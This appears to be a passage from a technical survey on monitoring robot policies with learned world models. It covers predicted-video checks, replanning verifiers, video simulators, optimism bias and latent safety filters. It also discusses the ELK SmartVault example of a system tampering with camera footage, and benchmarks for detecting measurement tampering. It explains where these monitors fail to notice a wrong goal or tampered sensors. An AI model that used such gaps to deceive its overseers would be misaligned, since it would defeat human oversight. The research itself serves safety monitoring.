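The share of the WAM's videos that ended with the task complete rose from 18 percent after 500 training steps to 50 percent after 15,000. The task was complete in 6 to 13 percent of the predicted consequences of the model's actions throughout training, and the final gap between the two rates was 41 percentage points.

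An overseer who treats the video as a statement of intent may therefore be looking at a picture of the finished task rather than of what the arm is about to do. This is probably partly because demonstrations nearly always end well, so a network trained to continue them will tend to draw a good ending. The network only has to get the appearance roughly right to draw closed cups in a stack, but the motor commands have to be right to within a few millimetres.

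The real gap may be smaller than 41 points, because neither figure was measured on the robot. On the real arm, the fine-tuned policy succeeded in 43.4 percent of its attempts, averaged over the four tasks. That is much closer to the 50 percent in the videos than to the 6 to 13 percent from Ctrl-World. The figures may come from different training checkpoints and a different mix of tasks, but Ctrl-World or the classifier probably underestimated how well the actions work. Qiao and colleagues warn that success inside Ctrl-World doesn't directly track success on the robot, though they still use the disagreement as a training reward.

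An inverse-dynamics WAM might show a smaller gap, since it computes its actions from the video. Even with this kind of model, a video of a mug arriving at the table is good evidence about the robot's aim only if the actions usually produce what the video shows.

### Replanning when prediction and reality part

A WAM can plan many actions at once, but the robot doesn't have to execute them all before planning again. Executing more of them is faster but lets errors build up, while executing fewer requires more calls to a slow network. *When to Trust Imagination* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to choose the number by comparing the predicted outcome with what happens. Its system, FFDC-WAM, adds a small verifier to a WAM called Motus.

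While the robot executes a plan of up to 64 actions, the verifier receives the latest camera image, the predicted video from just before and just after the present moment, the next planned actions and an encoding of the instruction. It outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. If this is below 0.5, the robot drops the rest of the plan and the WAM makes a new one. The WAM's outputs stay in memory, so the verifier has to process only the newest image, and one check takes 0.015 seconds.

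Wang and colleagues trained the verifier on good and bad plans. The good plans came from demonstrations and successful runs. Some of the bad plans came from failed runs, and the researchers made the others from good plans by swapping actions, reversing the gripper's commands, adding noise to the second half or shrinking the last movements.

They also tried two simpler gates that looked only at how similar the predicted and real images were. The table gives success rates over 50 simulated tasks, with 100 runs of each task per column:

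| When the robot replans | Standard scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| After every 64 actions, with no check | 87.5% | 87.4% |
| When the latents differ too much | 85.8% | 85.4% |
| When the pixels differ too much | 86.7% | 85.1% |
| When the FFDC verifier's confidence drops | 88.9% | 88.2% |

Both simple gates did worse than no check. Wang and colleagues had expected image mismatch to be an unreliable trigger, because a robot can stray from the predicted path and still finish the job, while a slight slip in the grip can ruin the next movement but barely change the image. The full verifier did better than no check by only about one percentage point.

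The verifier helped more on a real two-armed robot, where success over six tasks averaged 75 percent with it and 62 percent without it. A version that replanned after every 16 actions reached 66 percent and took twice as long as FFDC-WAM. In one block-moving run, the robot executed a full plan of 64 actions and began another. The verifier's confidence fell after 16 actions of the second plan, and the robot completed the task with a new plan of 19 actions.

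As a monitor, the verifier had an AUROC of 0.786 over about 2,000 simulated episodes. Matching runs without a verifier failed 78 percent of the time where the verifier had called for a new plan, and 32 percent of the time where it had let the plan continue.

The predicted video seems to matter. Success on the five hardest tasks fell from 76.4 to 71.6 percent when Wang and colleagues removed the video from the verifier's inputs, and to 72.4 percent when they removed the real image instead. With 500 runs per version, some of that difference could be due to chance.

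Replanning, like resampling a chunk, can correct a slip but doesn't change the policy's goal. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that the verifier's examples of failed and spoiled plans may not cover everything that can go wrong on real robots.

### Estimating the mismatch before the robot moves

An overseer can compare a prediction with reality only after the robot has acted. In *World-Coherent Decoding*, Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026) look for an earlier signal. Their method has LingBot-VA generate several candidate videos for the same moment, each from different random noise and with its own action chunk. It then picks the candidate with the lowest combined score on two measures.

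One measure is the *surprisal* of the video, which is high when the video is improbable by the network's own standards. Flow matching carries random noise step by step to a finished video. Where the network's directions push neighbouring paths apart, probability thins out, and where they draw the paths together, it builds up. The *divergence* is the rate of spreading at a point, and adding it up along the path gives

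surprisal = −log p(starting noise) + sum of (divergence × step length)

The other measure, *path effort*, is how much the network revised the action chunk while generating it. The mean squared change at each step is divided by the step length, and the results are added up. Suppose a single command moves from 0 to 1 in two steps of length 0.5. If it changes by 0.5 each time, the effort is 0.25/0.5 + 0.25/0.5 = 1. If it rises by 1.5 and then falls by 0.5, the effort is 2.25/0.5 + 0.25/0.5 = 5. Zhang and colleagues take this kind of detour as a sign that the chosen future is hard to act out.

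After the robot acts, the method measures the mismatch between the chosen video and the real images. If the mismatch is twice its past average, the method gives the video measure half its usual weight in the next decision. Each comparison also becomes a training example for a small network that learns to predict the mismatch from how the generator produced the video. Once the network has enough examples, it replaces surprisal, which takes a lot of computation.

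Zhang and colleagues tested this on simulated tasks in randomised scenes, using a version of LingBot-VA trained on few such scenes. The success rate rose from 55.8 to 60.9 percent overall, and from 30 to 46 percent on the longest tasks. A fully trained LingBot-VA had little room to improve, and its success rate rose from 91.6 to 92.3 percent.

Path effort alone gave 55.1 percent and surprisal alone gave 55.4 percent, so neither improved on the original policy. The small network alone reached 59.3 percent. Most of the benefit therefore came from comparing past predictions with what happened.

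The mismatch is less useful as a warning of failure than as a way to choose between candidates. Zhang and colleagues sorted episodes by their mismatch over the first three chunks. The failure rate was 4.9 percent in the quarter with the smallest mismatch and 21.2 percent in the quarter with the largest. If an overseer stopped every episode in that last quarter, nearly four out of five of the stopped episodes would otherwise have succeeded.

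Ruan and colleagues tried a selection rule that takes less compute. They generated eight candidate futures, averaged them and executed the candidate closest to the average, on the theory that individual errors cancel out. LingBot-VA's success rate rose from 90.2 to 93.0 percent. Cosmos-Policy's rose from 66.6 to 67.3 percent, which is about eight extra successes in 1,200 trials and could easily be chance.

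Rules like these favour predictable futures, and background collapse shows that the most predictable future is one in which nothing happens. Success improved in the tests, which suggests that this bias didn't dominate there.

### Harm that the camera does not record

A predicted image can match the real one in every pixel and still omit what makes the situation dangerous. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this with a robot arm that held a pan of wax over a hotplate. A safety filter that could override the policy had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C, relying on a separately trained world model. The filter lifted the pan in time in all 20 trials with colour and thermal cameras, but failed in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone.

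They call this an *estimation gap*, because the images don't show whether the situation is already unsafe. Their other experiment shows a *prediction gap*, in which the camera records the harm only once it happens. The arm tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. With colour images alone, the world model predicted a less than 20 percent chance of a spill for more than half of the action chunks that then caused one. When it also had a touch sensor on the gripper, it made that mistake for only one chunk in 50 trials.

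Developers can look for an estimation gap before they deploy a robot. Kim and colleagues estimate the share of the uncertainty about safety that an image removes:

(H(label) − H(label | image)) / H(label)

Here H is the entropy of the label "safe" or "unsafe", first without the image and then with it. The share was 22 percent for colour images of the wax and 80 percent for thermal images. The accuracies were much closer, at 87 and 97 percent, because most moments were safe and a classifier that always answers "safe" is usually right.

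They also found partial remedies for robots that have only a colour camera. For the wax, they trained the world model to predict thermal images from colour ones. The filter then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but often too early and at widely varying temperatures, since the colour image held little information about heat. For the rice, they calibrated the alarm on 50 recorded spills. Spills fell to 14 percent of the trials with a full bottle, but the robot refused to tip an empty bottle 82 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent with the touch sensor.

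These remedies depend on somebody knowing that heat or the bottle's contents matter. In the kitchen, a jar of hot fat and a jar of cold fat look the same on video, so they get the same prediction and consistency score. The check can't distinguish them without a thermal camera, or at least thermal recordings to train on.

### The vault and the diamond

An agent's actions can also make sensors give a false picture. The standard example is the SmartVault from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). An AI system protects a diamond by operating a vault whose machinery is too complicated for people to follow. One network predicts what the vault's camera will record after a given sequence of actions, and a planner searches for a sequence whose predicted footage looks good.

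Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, while others let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. In the theft case, the predicted and real footage both show a diamond on its stand, so the distance between them is about 0 and the consistency score is about 1, even though the diamond is gone. More accurate prediction doesn't help, because the network already predicted the footage correctly.

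The network may well represent the theft internally, since the footage depends on it. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose to train a *reporter*, an added component that answers questions such as "is the diamond still there?" from the network's internal activity. But people can mark its answers only in cases they understand. A reporter could learn to translate what the network represents, or to give the answer that a person watching the footage would give. Both kinds of reporter get full marks on every case that people can mark correctly, and their answers differ only when the footage misleads. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

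Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. No feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour can guarantee an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. Their example is a system that reads measurements of temperature, rain and wind, and answers questions about the weather. Nobody measures sunshine, so no reward can depend on it directly. A system that reports its best estimate of the sunshine can earn the same reward as one that reports what its evaluators would accept, in which case training doesn't favour the honest one.

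The theorem rules out only a guarantee of honesty, so training might still produce an honest result by luck or because honesty is easier to learn. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that use the network's internal activity as well as its answers.

### Detecting tampered measurements

One such method uses several sensors because they are harder to fool than one. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets that test whether a network's internal activity can reveal that its measurements are false. The simplest dataset recreates the vault in computer code. Short programs put a diamond object into a vault, then run a few lines that protect it and a few that try to steal it. Three measurements then check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints them.

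In an honest case, the diamond is there and all three measurements are positive. In a tampered case, the program has replaced the diamond with an equally hard rock and changed the other two measurements so that they always come out positive. The task is to give honest cases higher scores than tampered ones. Developers know whether the diamond is there only for a *trusted* set of simple programs, in which no tampering occurs. For the other programs, they have only the measurements.

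Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then tried several ways of detecting tampering from its activations. One method uses cases where the measurements disagree, such as when the contents are hard enough but not shiny. Disagreement suggests that tampering partly succeeded. They trained a probe to separate these cases from ones where the measurements agree, then applied it to cases where all three measurements are positive. They hoped that successful tampering would leave the same traces in the activations as partly successful tampering.

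On three of the four datasets, techniques of this sort beat simple baselines such as training only on the trusted cases. They did worse than a probe trained on the true answers, and much worse on a dataset of stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors. On the fourth dataset, where the task was to find faulty functions that pass all their tests, the simple baselines did better. The experiments used small language models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, and the researchers wrote the tampering into the data instead of training an agent that tampers.

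To use this on a robot, developers would need several sensors that fail in different ways, such as two cameras and a force sensor in the wrist, plus a set of runs in which people had checked the real outcome. If a cloth slipped over one camera, its readings would then disagree with the other sensors' readings. But no sensor is wrong when the robot brings the jar of fat instead of the mug, because "the gripper is holding something" and "an object has reached the table" are both true.

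### When the jar arrives as predicted

Suppose a WAM controls the kitchen robot and has learned to reach for the spot beside the kettle. On the morning with the jar, it may generate a video of the gripper lifting the jar. The real images match the video, so consistency is high and FFDC-WAM's verifier does not interrupt. An agent with the wrong goal can still predict its own actions very well, and the better it predicts them, the less often this check interrupts it.

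Qiao and colleagues' results make it plausible that the predicted video could also show a mug because every recording from this kitchen ended with one. When the gripper closes on a jar, the prediction no longer matches what happens. This mismatch is a useful warning, but a new plan from the same network starts with the jar already in the gripper.

If the video does show the jar, it lets an overseer see the predicted outcome before the arm moves, which a VLA doesn't. Someone or something still has to judge whether that outcome is wanted. A vision-language judge like Sentinel's could do this from the predicted video if it answered quickly enough and had a clear instruction. It would make that decision without comparing the prediction with what actually happens.

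The judge could object only as far ahead as the predicted video runs, which is 1.6 seconds for a DreamZero chunk. That is enough to stop the gripper from closing on the jar. But if the instruction allows the robot to pick up the jar, the danger is where the robot takes it. The breakfast table appears in the predicted video perhaps a second before the jar gets there, so the judge has to decide what to do when the robot is already carrying hot fat.

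## Testing a policy inside a learned simulator

A WAM's predicted video covers only the next second or two, which is too short to show where the robot will take the jar of fat. An overseer can look further ahead by running the whole task in a simulator before deployment. The simulators in this section are *video world models*, networks trained to predict what the cameras will record next, given the current images and the robot's commands. They work with any policy that acts on camera images, including a VLA that predicts no video itself. Since no real object can spill or break, the overseer can also test situations too dangerous to set up in a real kitchen.

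### From one frame to a whole run

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team built such a simulator from Veo 2, the company's text-to-video model, and describes it in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). The team fine-tuned Veo on robot recordings until it could take a starting image and a list of future arm positions and generate the matching video. The robot has four cameras, so the network generates all four views together, as tiles of one picture. A simulated run goes as follows:

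1. The overseer supplies an instruction and a first frame from each camera.
2. The policy outputs an action chunk, which for this robot covers one second of movement.
3. The video model generates what the cameras would record if the arm carried out the chunk.
4. The policy receives the generated images as if they were real and outputs its next chunk. This continues for eight seconds.
5. A person watches the video and marks the task as done or not done.

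Yang, in *WorldGym*, gives the last step to a vision-language model instead.

A conventional physics simulator can do the same job, but someone has to model every object in the scene, and these simulators handle cloth and liquids badly. A video model learns how such things look and move from ordinary footage, but nothing forces it to obey physics. *Robotic Video World Models*, a survey by Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), describes generated videos in which objects appear, vanish or deform in impossible ways.

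Some of the tests below use an easier procedure called replay. Researchers feed the world model the full list of commands from a past run, so the policy never has to react to a generated image. Replay shows whether the world model predicts well, but an overseer can't use it to learn what an untried policy would do. The recorded commands may also reveal the outcome, since a robot that has missed a cup will often go back for it.

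### Staging a scene

The Gemini Robotics Team creates a new situation by editing the first frame. An image editor changes the overhead picture to match a written description, for example by adding an object, and a second version of Veo generates the other three views.

For its safety tests, the team generated requests and scenes that contained a hazard, such as a knife, a hot object or a person nearby. A language model kept only the cases in which the danger depended on both the scene and the request, and in which the request was ambiguous. For example, "Pick up the bottle" would qualify if there were several bottles and one was unsafe. The team left out requests that are dangerous whatever the policy does, such as pouring bleach onto an electronic device, because a filter could reject those without a simulation. The tests revealed potentially unsafe behaviour, and the team reproduced examples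 on the real robot.

Staged scenes can also provide evidence about a policy's goal. In one familiar task, the robot had to put a banana in a bowl. When the team added a pink brush to the picture and changed the instruction to ask for the brush, the policy still went for the banana. Many of its failures with unfamiliar objects were of this kind. A monitor that checks only the quality of the movement could easily miss them, because the policy is good at reaching for bananas, but anyone watching the generated video can see which object the arm is heading for.

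### Predicted and real success rates

This evidence is only as reliable as the simulator. Researchers usually test a simulator by running several policies in it and on a real robot, then comparing the success rates. The Gemini Robotics Team did this with eight versions of its policy in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulated success rates ranked the versions accurately but were lower than the real ones.

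The team also recreated the edited scenes with real objects. For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that extra soft toys on the table would hurt performance least, a coloured cloth in the background would hurt it more, and an unfamiliar target object would hurt it most. All the policies had low success rates with unfamiliar objects, which made it hard to distinguish between them using the simulator.

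In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained their simulator on 30 hours of data from a robot playing with objects. A vision-language model proposed tasks and a vision-language-action model (VLA) attempted them, for up to eight hours at a time without supervision. The researchers then tested 18 policies of widely varying skill on tasks such as stacking blocks and folding a towel.

The other two comparisons use replay. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present HF-WM, a world model trained on recordings of human hands and robots. They replayed the commands of six policies from the same 90 real sessions, and GPT-5 judged the videos. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays commands from four VLAs on three two-armed tasks and compares the results with those from a physics simulator rather than real robots.

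The table gives the correlation between predicted and actual success rates. A correlation of 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation.

| Simulator | Success rates compared | Source of the commands | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veo | One policy in four kinds of altered scene | Policy reacting to generated images | 0.86 |
| PlayWorld | 18 policies, with 20 real and 50 simulated runs each | Policy reacting to generated images | 0.88 |
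| HF-WM | 6 policies, with 90 runs each | Replay | 0.98 |
| DreamTrue | 24 combinations of policy, task and setting, with 10 runs each | Replay | 0.96 |

HF-WM's predicted success rates were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. DreamTrue's were off by 7.1 points on runs where those of Ctrl-World, the older world model that Qiao and colleagues used, were off by 12.9.

These correlations don't rank the simulators, because the policies and tasks differ. Veo's correlation is based on very few points. PlayWorld's is lower than HF-WM's, but it comes from a harder test. Even a perfect simulator would have scored below 1 on that test, because real results vary by chance. A policy with a true success rate of 50% can easily succeed in anywhere from 6 to 14 of 20 real runs.

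### Right about the rate, wrong about the run

A simulator can predict success rates very well and still be wrong about many individual runs. In Li and colleagues' test, 96 of the 240 runs succeeded, and DreamTrue's videos showed 97 successes. But 12 of those 97 runs had really failed, and another 11 runs looked like failures in the videos when they had succeeded. The error in the overall rate is

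(false successes − false failures) / runs = (12 − 11) / 240 = 0.4 percentage points

The two kinds of mistake cancel out in the rate, but 23 of the 240 verdicts, nearly one in ten, were wrong, so an overseer who wants to know about one particular run could still be misled.

As an extreme case, suppose three policies succeed in 20, 50 and 80 percent of their real runs, and a simulator ignores their commands and picks successes at random at those same rates. Over many runs, the correlation between simulated and real success rates would be almost exactly 1, but the simulator's prediction for any single run of the middle policy would be no better than a coin toss.

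Correlation is also unaffected by errors of scale. If the simulator predicted 10, 25 and 40 percent for those three policies, the correlation would still be exactly 1. This is how the Veo simulator can rank policies well even though the success rates it predicts are too low.

There is fairly good evidence that these simulators can help a developer choose between policies, but finding a rare harm requires a much more accurate simulator. If a policy does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000, and the simulator misjudges danger as often as DreamTrue misjudges success, an overseer would get about 96 wrong verdicts for every dangerous run.

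### Optimism bias

Some of these mistakes have a systematic cause. Robot recordings contain few missed grasps and dropped objects, so a world model trained on them, like the WAM in Qiao and colleagues' tests, may generate a success even when the commands should lead to failure. For example, the gripper closes beside the cup, and the cup rises with it anyway. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MIRABENCH*, call this *optimism bias*. They suggest that the model in effect multiplies two factors:

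p(video | first frame, commands) ∝ p(video | first frame) × (adjustment for the commands)

The first factor is what usually happens in a scene like this one. Suppose 95 percent of the recordings that start this way end in success, so the odds of success are 19 to 1. The commands show a clumsy grasp, and the model treats this as evidence of 5 to 1 for failure. This lowers the odds of success to 19/5, or 3.8 to 1, so the model still generates a success 79 percent of the time, which is too often for such a clumsy grasp.

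To measure the bias, Yang and colleagues took commands from successful runs and spoiled them in one of six ways:

- halving the strength of the grip
- opening the hand in the middle of the carry
- opening the hand slightly too early
- shaking the arms during contact
- tilting the wrists
- making the arm reach 30 percent too far

The researchers designed each change to the commands so that the task would have to fail under real physics. People then compared the model's video for the original commands with its video for the changed ones, judging whether the outcome had changed as much as it should have and whether the second video still showed a success.

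| Model | Clips | Video changed too little | Video still showed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo-2B | 30 | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| Happy Horse | 29 | 62.1% | 37.9% |
| Wan2.1-14B | 29 | 3.4% | 0% |

The samples are small, and 3.4 percent is a single clip. The models also had different tasks. DreamDojo received motor commands, as an overseer's simulator would. Happy Horse and Wan2.1 are general video generators. They received a written description of the failure, such as the robot letting go of the apple too soon, so they only had to illustrate it.

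More seriously, another table in the same paper reverses the ranking, giving bias rates of 23.3, 35.7 and 50.0 percent for the same three models. The figures are therefore better evidence that the bias exists than that one model is more biased than another.

Yang and colleagues' larger automated test supports their explanation. After DreamDojo-2B was fine-tuned on mostly successful recordings of one humanoid robot, 92 percent of its videos for normal commands showed the robot completing the task, up from 14 percent. With spoiled commands, the share of videos that still showed the failure fell from 48.7 to 23.1 percent. For a version with seven times as many parameters, that share was only 12.8 percent both before and after fine-tuning.

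Yin and colleagues saw the same problem in simulators they had trained on human demonstrations, where false successes were the most common error. Their remedy is to train on the play data, which contains many missed grasps, slips and collisions. But variety alone isn't enough. A simulator trained on recordings of people freely playing with the objects by remote control predicted success rates least accurately and often generated blurry video, perhaps because people don't move the robot as policies do.

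DreamTrue and HF-WM need no new recordings. They alter recorded commands, have the model generate what would follow, and reward it for videos that look physically possible. HF-WM also rewards it for videos that match the altered commands. The true outcome of an altered command is unknown, but some errors are recognizable without it, such as a cup that rises without being gripped. In DreamTrue, this training cut the share of altered runs with an impossible interaction from 48 to 6 percent. The reward comes from a network that receives only the video, so it can miss an error that the arm hides from the cameras.

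Some simulators overestimate a policy's success and others underestimate it, so an overseer can't correct for optimism by subtracting a fixed amount. The Veo simulator underestimates success. Ctrl-World overestimated it by 5.4 points in Li and colleagues' test, but probably underestimated it in Qiao and colleagues' work on WAMs.

The bias matters most when the danger is an accident. If the kitchen robot grips the jar too weakly and would spill the fat, an optimistic simulator may show the jar arriving safely. The bias matters less for identifying the robot's target, since the robot has usually chosen it before the arm touches anything.

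### Long runs, strange states and unreliable judges

Errors also build up over time. Suppose the simulator gets each second of video essentially right 98 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake. An eight-second run then has an 85 percent chance (0.98⁸) of staying right throughout, and a one-minute run has a 30 percent chance. After a mistake, the policy reacts to a scene that would never have occurred, so its later choices are poor evidence too. Unlike DreamZero, a simulator has no real frames to correct its predictions. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that errors still accumulate over long runs in PlayWorld.

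A policy can also reach states absent from the simulator's training data. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, the weaker simulators then either drifted back toward a familiar outcome or produced obviously degraded video. An overseer can spot degraded video but may mistake a familiar outcome for a valid result. Training a policy inside the simulator may steer it toward these unfamiliar states. When Yin and colleagues trained a policy in a simulator built from human demonstrations, it began to exploit the simulator's mistakes, and its success rate on the real robot fell.

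The person or model judging the video can also be wrong. The vision-language model that scored Yang and colleagues' larger test matched human labels on 87.8 percent of the labelled clips, but it identified only a third of Happy Horse's biased clips. HF-WM's small error in success rates reflects mistakes by both the world model and GPT-5, some of which may have cancelled out.

### Moving the mug

The kitchen robot's developers could use such a simulator to find out whether the robot aims at the mug or at the place where the mug usually stands. They start with a photograph of the kitchen, edit it to make several scenes, and give the same instruction in each, "bring the mug to the breakfast table". "The usual place" could mean the spot beside the kettle, wherever the kettle is, or a fixed point on the worktop, so they also need a scene in which the kettle has moved.

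| Staged scene | If it aims at the mug | If it aims beside the kettle | If it aims at a fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug beside the kettle, as in training | Reaches for the mug | Reaches for the mug | Reaches for the mug |
| Mug by the sink, jar beside the kettle | Reaches for the mug | Reaches for the jar | Reaches for the jar |
| Mug by the sink, kettle and jar moved to the far end | Reaches for the mug | Reaches for the jar | Reaches for empty worktop |

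The judge should record which object the gripper approaches first rather than whether the task succeeded. This limits the test to the first few seconds and mostly avoids the contact physics that these simulators get wrong.

Suppose a robot that aims at the mug would still reach for the jar in 10 percent of runs in the second scene, because of a clumsy edit or a bad frame, while a robot that aims at the usual place would do so in 90 percent. One reach for the jar multiplies the odds that the robot aims at the usual place by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Three reaches would multiply those odds by 729 if the errors were independent across runs, but they may not be. If the image editor draws mugs that the policy doesn't recognise, every run will go wrong in the same way. The developers should therefore vary the mug, the lighting and the editing, and include some scenes that they physically arranged and photographed.

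If the robot keeps reaching for the jar, the developers have strong evidence that it isn't reliably aiming at the mug, and the third scene suggests what it is aiming at instead. They still don't know how often this would happen in a real kitchen, but they can now put a jar of cold water beside the real kettle and see what the robot does. They could have tested this one hazard without the simulator, but the simulator lets them try hundreds of arrangements and find the few worth setting up.

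If the robot reaches for the mug every time, that is evidence against the two rival aims in the table. But no scene contained a white jar, so the robot might still be aiming at any white object of about that size. A language model could suggest more rival aims, much as the Gemini Robotics Team generated its hazardous scenes, though the list would never be complete. Even if the simulator is perfect, fifty clean runs are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 percent. The generated video, like a real one, also wouldn't show whether the fat was hot.

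## Blocking unsafe actions with a learned world model

Simulator tests before deployment will miss some hazards, so an overseer may also want to check each action as the policy proposes it. Generating several seconds of video for every action would usually take too long, so a *latent safety filter* predicts only the next latent, a compressed list of numbers representing what the cameras record. If the prediction looks dangerous, the filter overrides the policy. It needs only the images and the proposed action, so it works with any policy, including one that produces no natural-language reasoning. It can also stop a skilful robot with the wrong goal, if pursuing that goal leads to something people have labelled as harm.

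### From camera image to override

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced the method. Each decision goes as follows:

1. An encoder turns the camera images into a latent *z*.
2. The policy proposes an action *a*.
3. A world model *f* predicts the next latent, f(z, a).
4. A trained network *V*, the safety value, scores that latent.
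5. If the score is above a threshold δ, the robot carries out *a*. Otherwise a fallback controller, π_safe, chooses the action.

Written as a switching rule, the last step is

executed action = a if V(f(z, a)) > δ, otherwise π_safe(z)

To build *V*, people label recorded images as safe or unsafe, and developers train a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive for safe latents and negative for unsafe ones. The classifier alone would react too late, because a jar that is toppling hasn't spilled yet. *V* therefore measures the worst moment still to come if the robot does everything it can to avoid failure. It satisfies the *safety Bellman equation*:

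V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a))}

The maximum picks the safest available action, and the minimum keeps the lower of present and future safety. If V(z) is negative, the world model predicts that no sequence of actions can prevent a failure. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards, so many good moments can outweigh a bad one, but they can't when the value is a minimum.

Suppose a robot is holding a jar upright, where ℓ is 1. It can keep the jar upright or tilt it to a position where ℓ is 0.4. Once the jar is tilted, the contents will spill whatever the robot does, and ℓ will be −1 from then on. The tilted position therefore has a value of min(0.4, −1) = −1 even though nothing has spilled yet, so the filter blocks the tilt.

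The upright jar should have a value of 1, but any number from −1 to 1 satisfies the equation, because holding the jar still leads back to the same state. Developers therefore train *V* on a version with a discount γ slightly below 1:

V(z) = (1 − γ) ℓ(z) + γ min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(f(z, a))}

With γ = 0.9, the value of the upright jar satisfies V = 0.1 + 0.9V, so V = 1. The tilted position has a value of 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.86.

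Developers solve this equation by reinforcement learning inside the world model. The algorithm tries actions on predicted latents, and the fallback controller chooses the actions with the highest value. The robot doesn't have to spill anything during this training, but the recordings used to train the world model and the classifier must include failures.

Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a real arm that picked up an opened bag of Skittles. The filter still occasionally let one or two sweets fall out. They think this happened largely because the cameras didn't show where the sweets were inside the bag. A more severe failure occurred when the open end was out of view.

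Kim and colleagues also describe a version for policies that output action chunks. The world model predicts the latents for the whole chunk, and a prepared backup movement takes over if the highest predicted probability of failure passes a limit. This version doesn't need *V*, but it can't detect a danger that begins after the chunk ends.

### When every network makes the same mistake

Developers train *V* on the world model's predictions, so *V* inherits the errors in those predictions. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on images of a small simulated car, but the recordings never showed the car entering one of the forbidden areas. When they had the model predict a drive into that area, its prediction showed the car suddenly reappearing somewhere safe. A filter that relied on this prediction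 would let the car drive in.

Their remedy, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It uses an *ensemble*, a set of networks that start from different random weights and all learn to predict the next latent. The networks should agree where the recordings contain plenty of examples and disagree elsewhere. UNISafe measures the disagreement as

u = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

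Suppose two networks predict whether a block will fall to the left or the right. If both give even odds, the averaged prediction and each separate prediction have an entropy of 1 bit, so *u* is zero. The outcome is random, but both networks assign it the same probabilities. If one network gives left a probability of 1 and the other gives right a probability of 1, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit but each separate prediction has an entropy of zero, so *u* is 1.

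UNISafe then replaces ℓ(z) with min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}, where ε is a conformally calibrated limit on *u* and κ is a positive constant. When *u* exceeds ε, the new score is negative, so the filter avoids the unfamiliar prediction as it would avoid a spill.

In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Over 1,000 starting positions, the policy failed 41 percent of the time without a filter, 30 percent with the original kind of latent filter and 20 percent with UNISafe. But the share of attempts that ran out of time rose from 1 to 8 percent.

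Seo and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction can be familiar and still wrong. Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, show how this can lead to a crash. They trained a world model on 1,500 drives by a simulated car, then added a slippery patch on which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. With UNISafe running, the car hit an obstacle, and the ensemble's disagreement stayed below the alarm threshold until the collision. The disagreement was no higher inside the patch than outside it.

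The networks agree even when they are wrong because they all learned from the same drives. If the car normally covers 10 centimetres between images, every network predicts about 10. On the patch the car covers 15 centimetres, so every network is wrong by about 5. The position and steering command are ordinary, so nothing in the ensemble's input indicates that the outcome will be different.

Cao and Bansal also tested ACoFi, a filter that adjusts its threshold when its safety score differs from an updated estimate made one step later. ACoFi missed the patch too, because the score and the estimate came from the same wrong world model.

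Longer predictions can hide errors in another way. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of five networks on the latents of a widely used kind of world model, in four simulated control tasks. When a prediction started from an unusual state, its latents tended to drift back toward familiar ones. The networks' disagreement then fell even though the prediction no longer matched the simulated body's movement. Some of the familiar latents also belonged to high-reward behaviour, which made the predicted results too good, like the optimism bias of video simulators. Berger and colleagues found that disagreement was still a reliable measure of uncertainty about a single step, but that it stopped tracking the error over many steps.

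### Letting observed errors widen the check

Cao and Bansal's own filter relies on the mismatch between prediction and reality. After each action, it measures the distance

e = ‖z − ẑ‖

where ẑ is the latent that the world model predicted and *z* is the latent that the encoder computes from the new image. The filter doesn't treat a large error as an alarm. It uses recent errors to choose a radius *q*, and then gives the next proposed action the lowest safety value anywhere within that radius of the predicted latent:

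V̄(ẑ) = the lowest V(z) for which ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ min(q, q_max)

Suppose *V* is 0.5 at the predicted latent, falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and must stay above 0.15. With a radius of 1, *V* can fall only to 0.3, so the robot carries out the action. With a radius of 2, *V* can fall to 0.1, so the fallback controller takes over.

To set the radius, the filter takes a high percentile of past errors and keeps adjusting which percentile it uses. This method is called adaptive conformal inference. After every step, the update is

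new αₜ = old αₜ + λ(α − miss)

Here *miss* is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, α is the target rate of misses, and λ controls how fast the filter adapts. The next radius is roughly the 1 − αₜ quantile of past errors. Cao and Bansal set α to 0.2 and λ to 0.05. If αₜ is 0.2, a miss lowers it to 0.16, which moves the radius from the 80th to the 84th percentile. Each step without a miss raises αₜ by 0.01, so four of these steps offset one miss.

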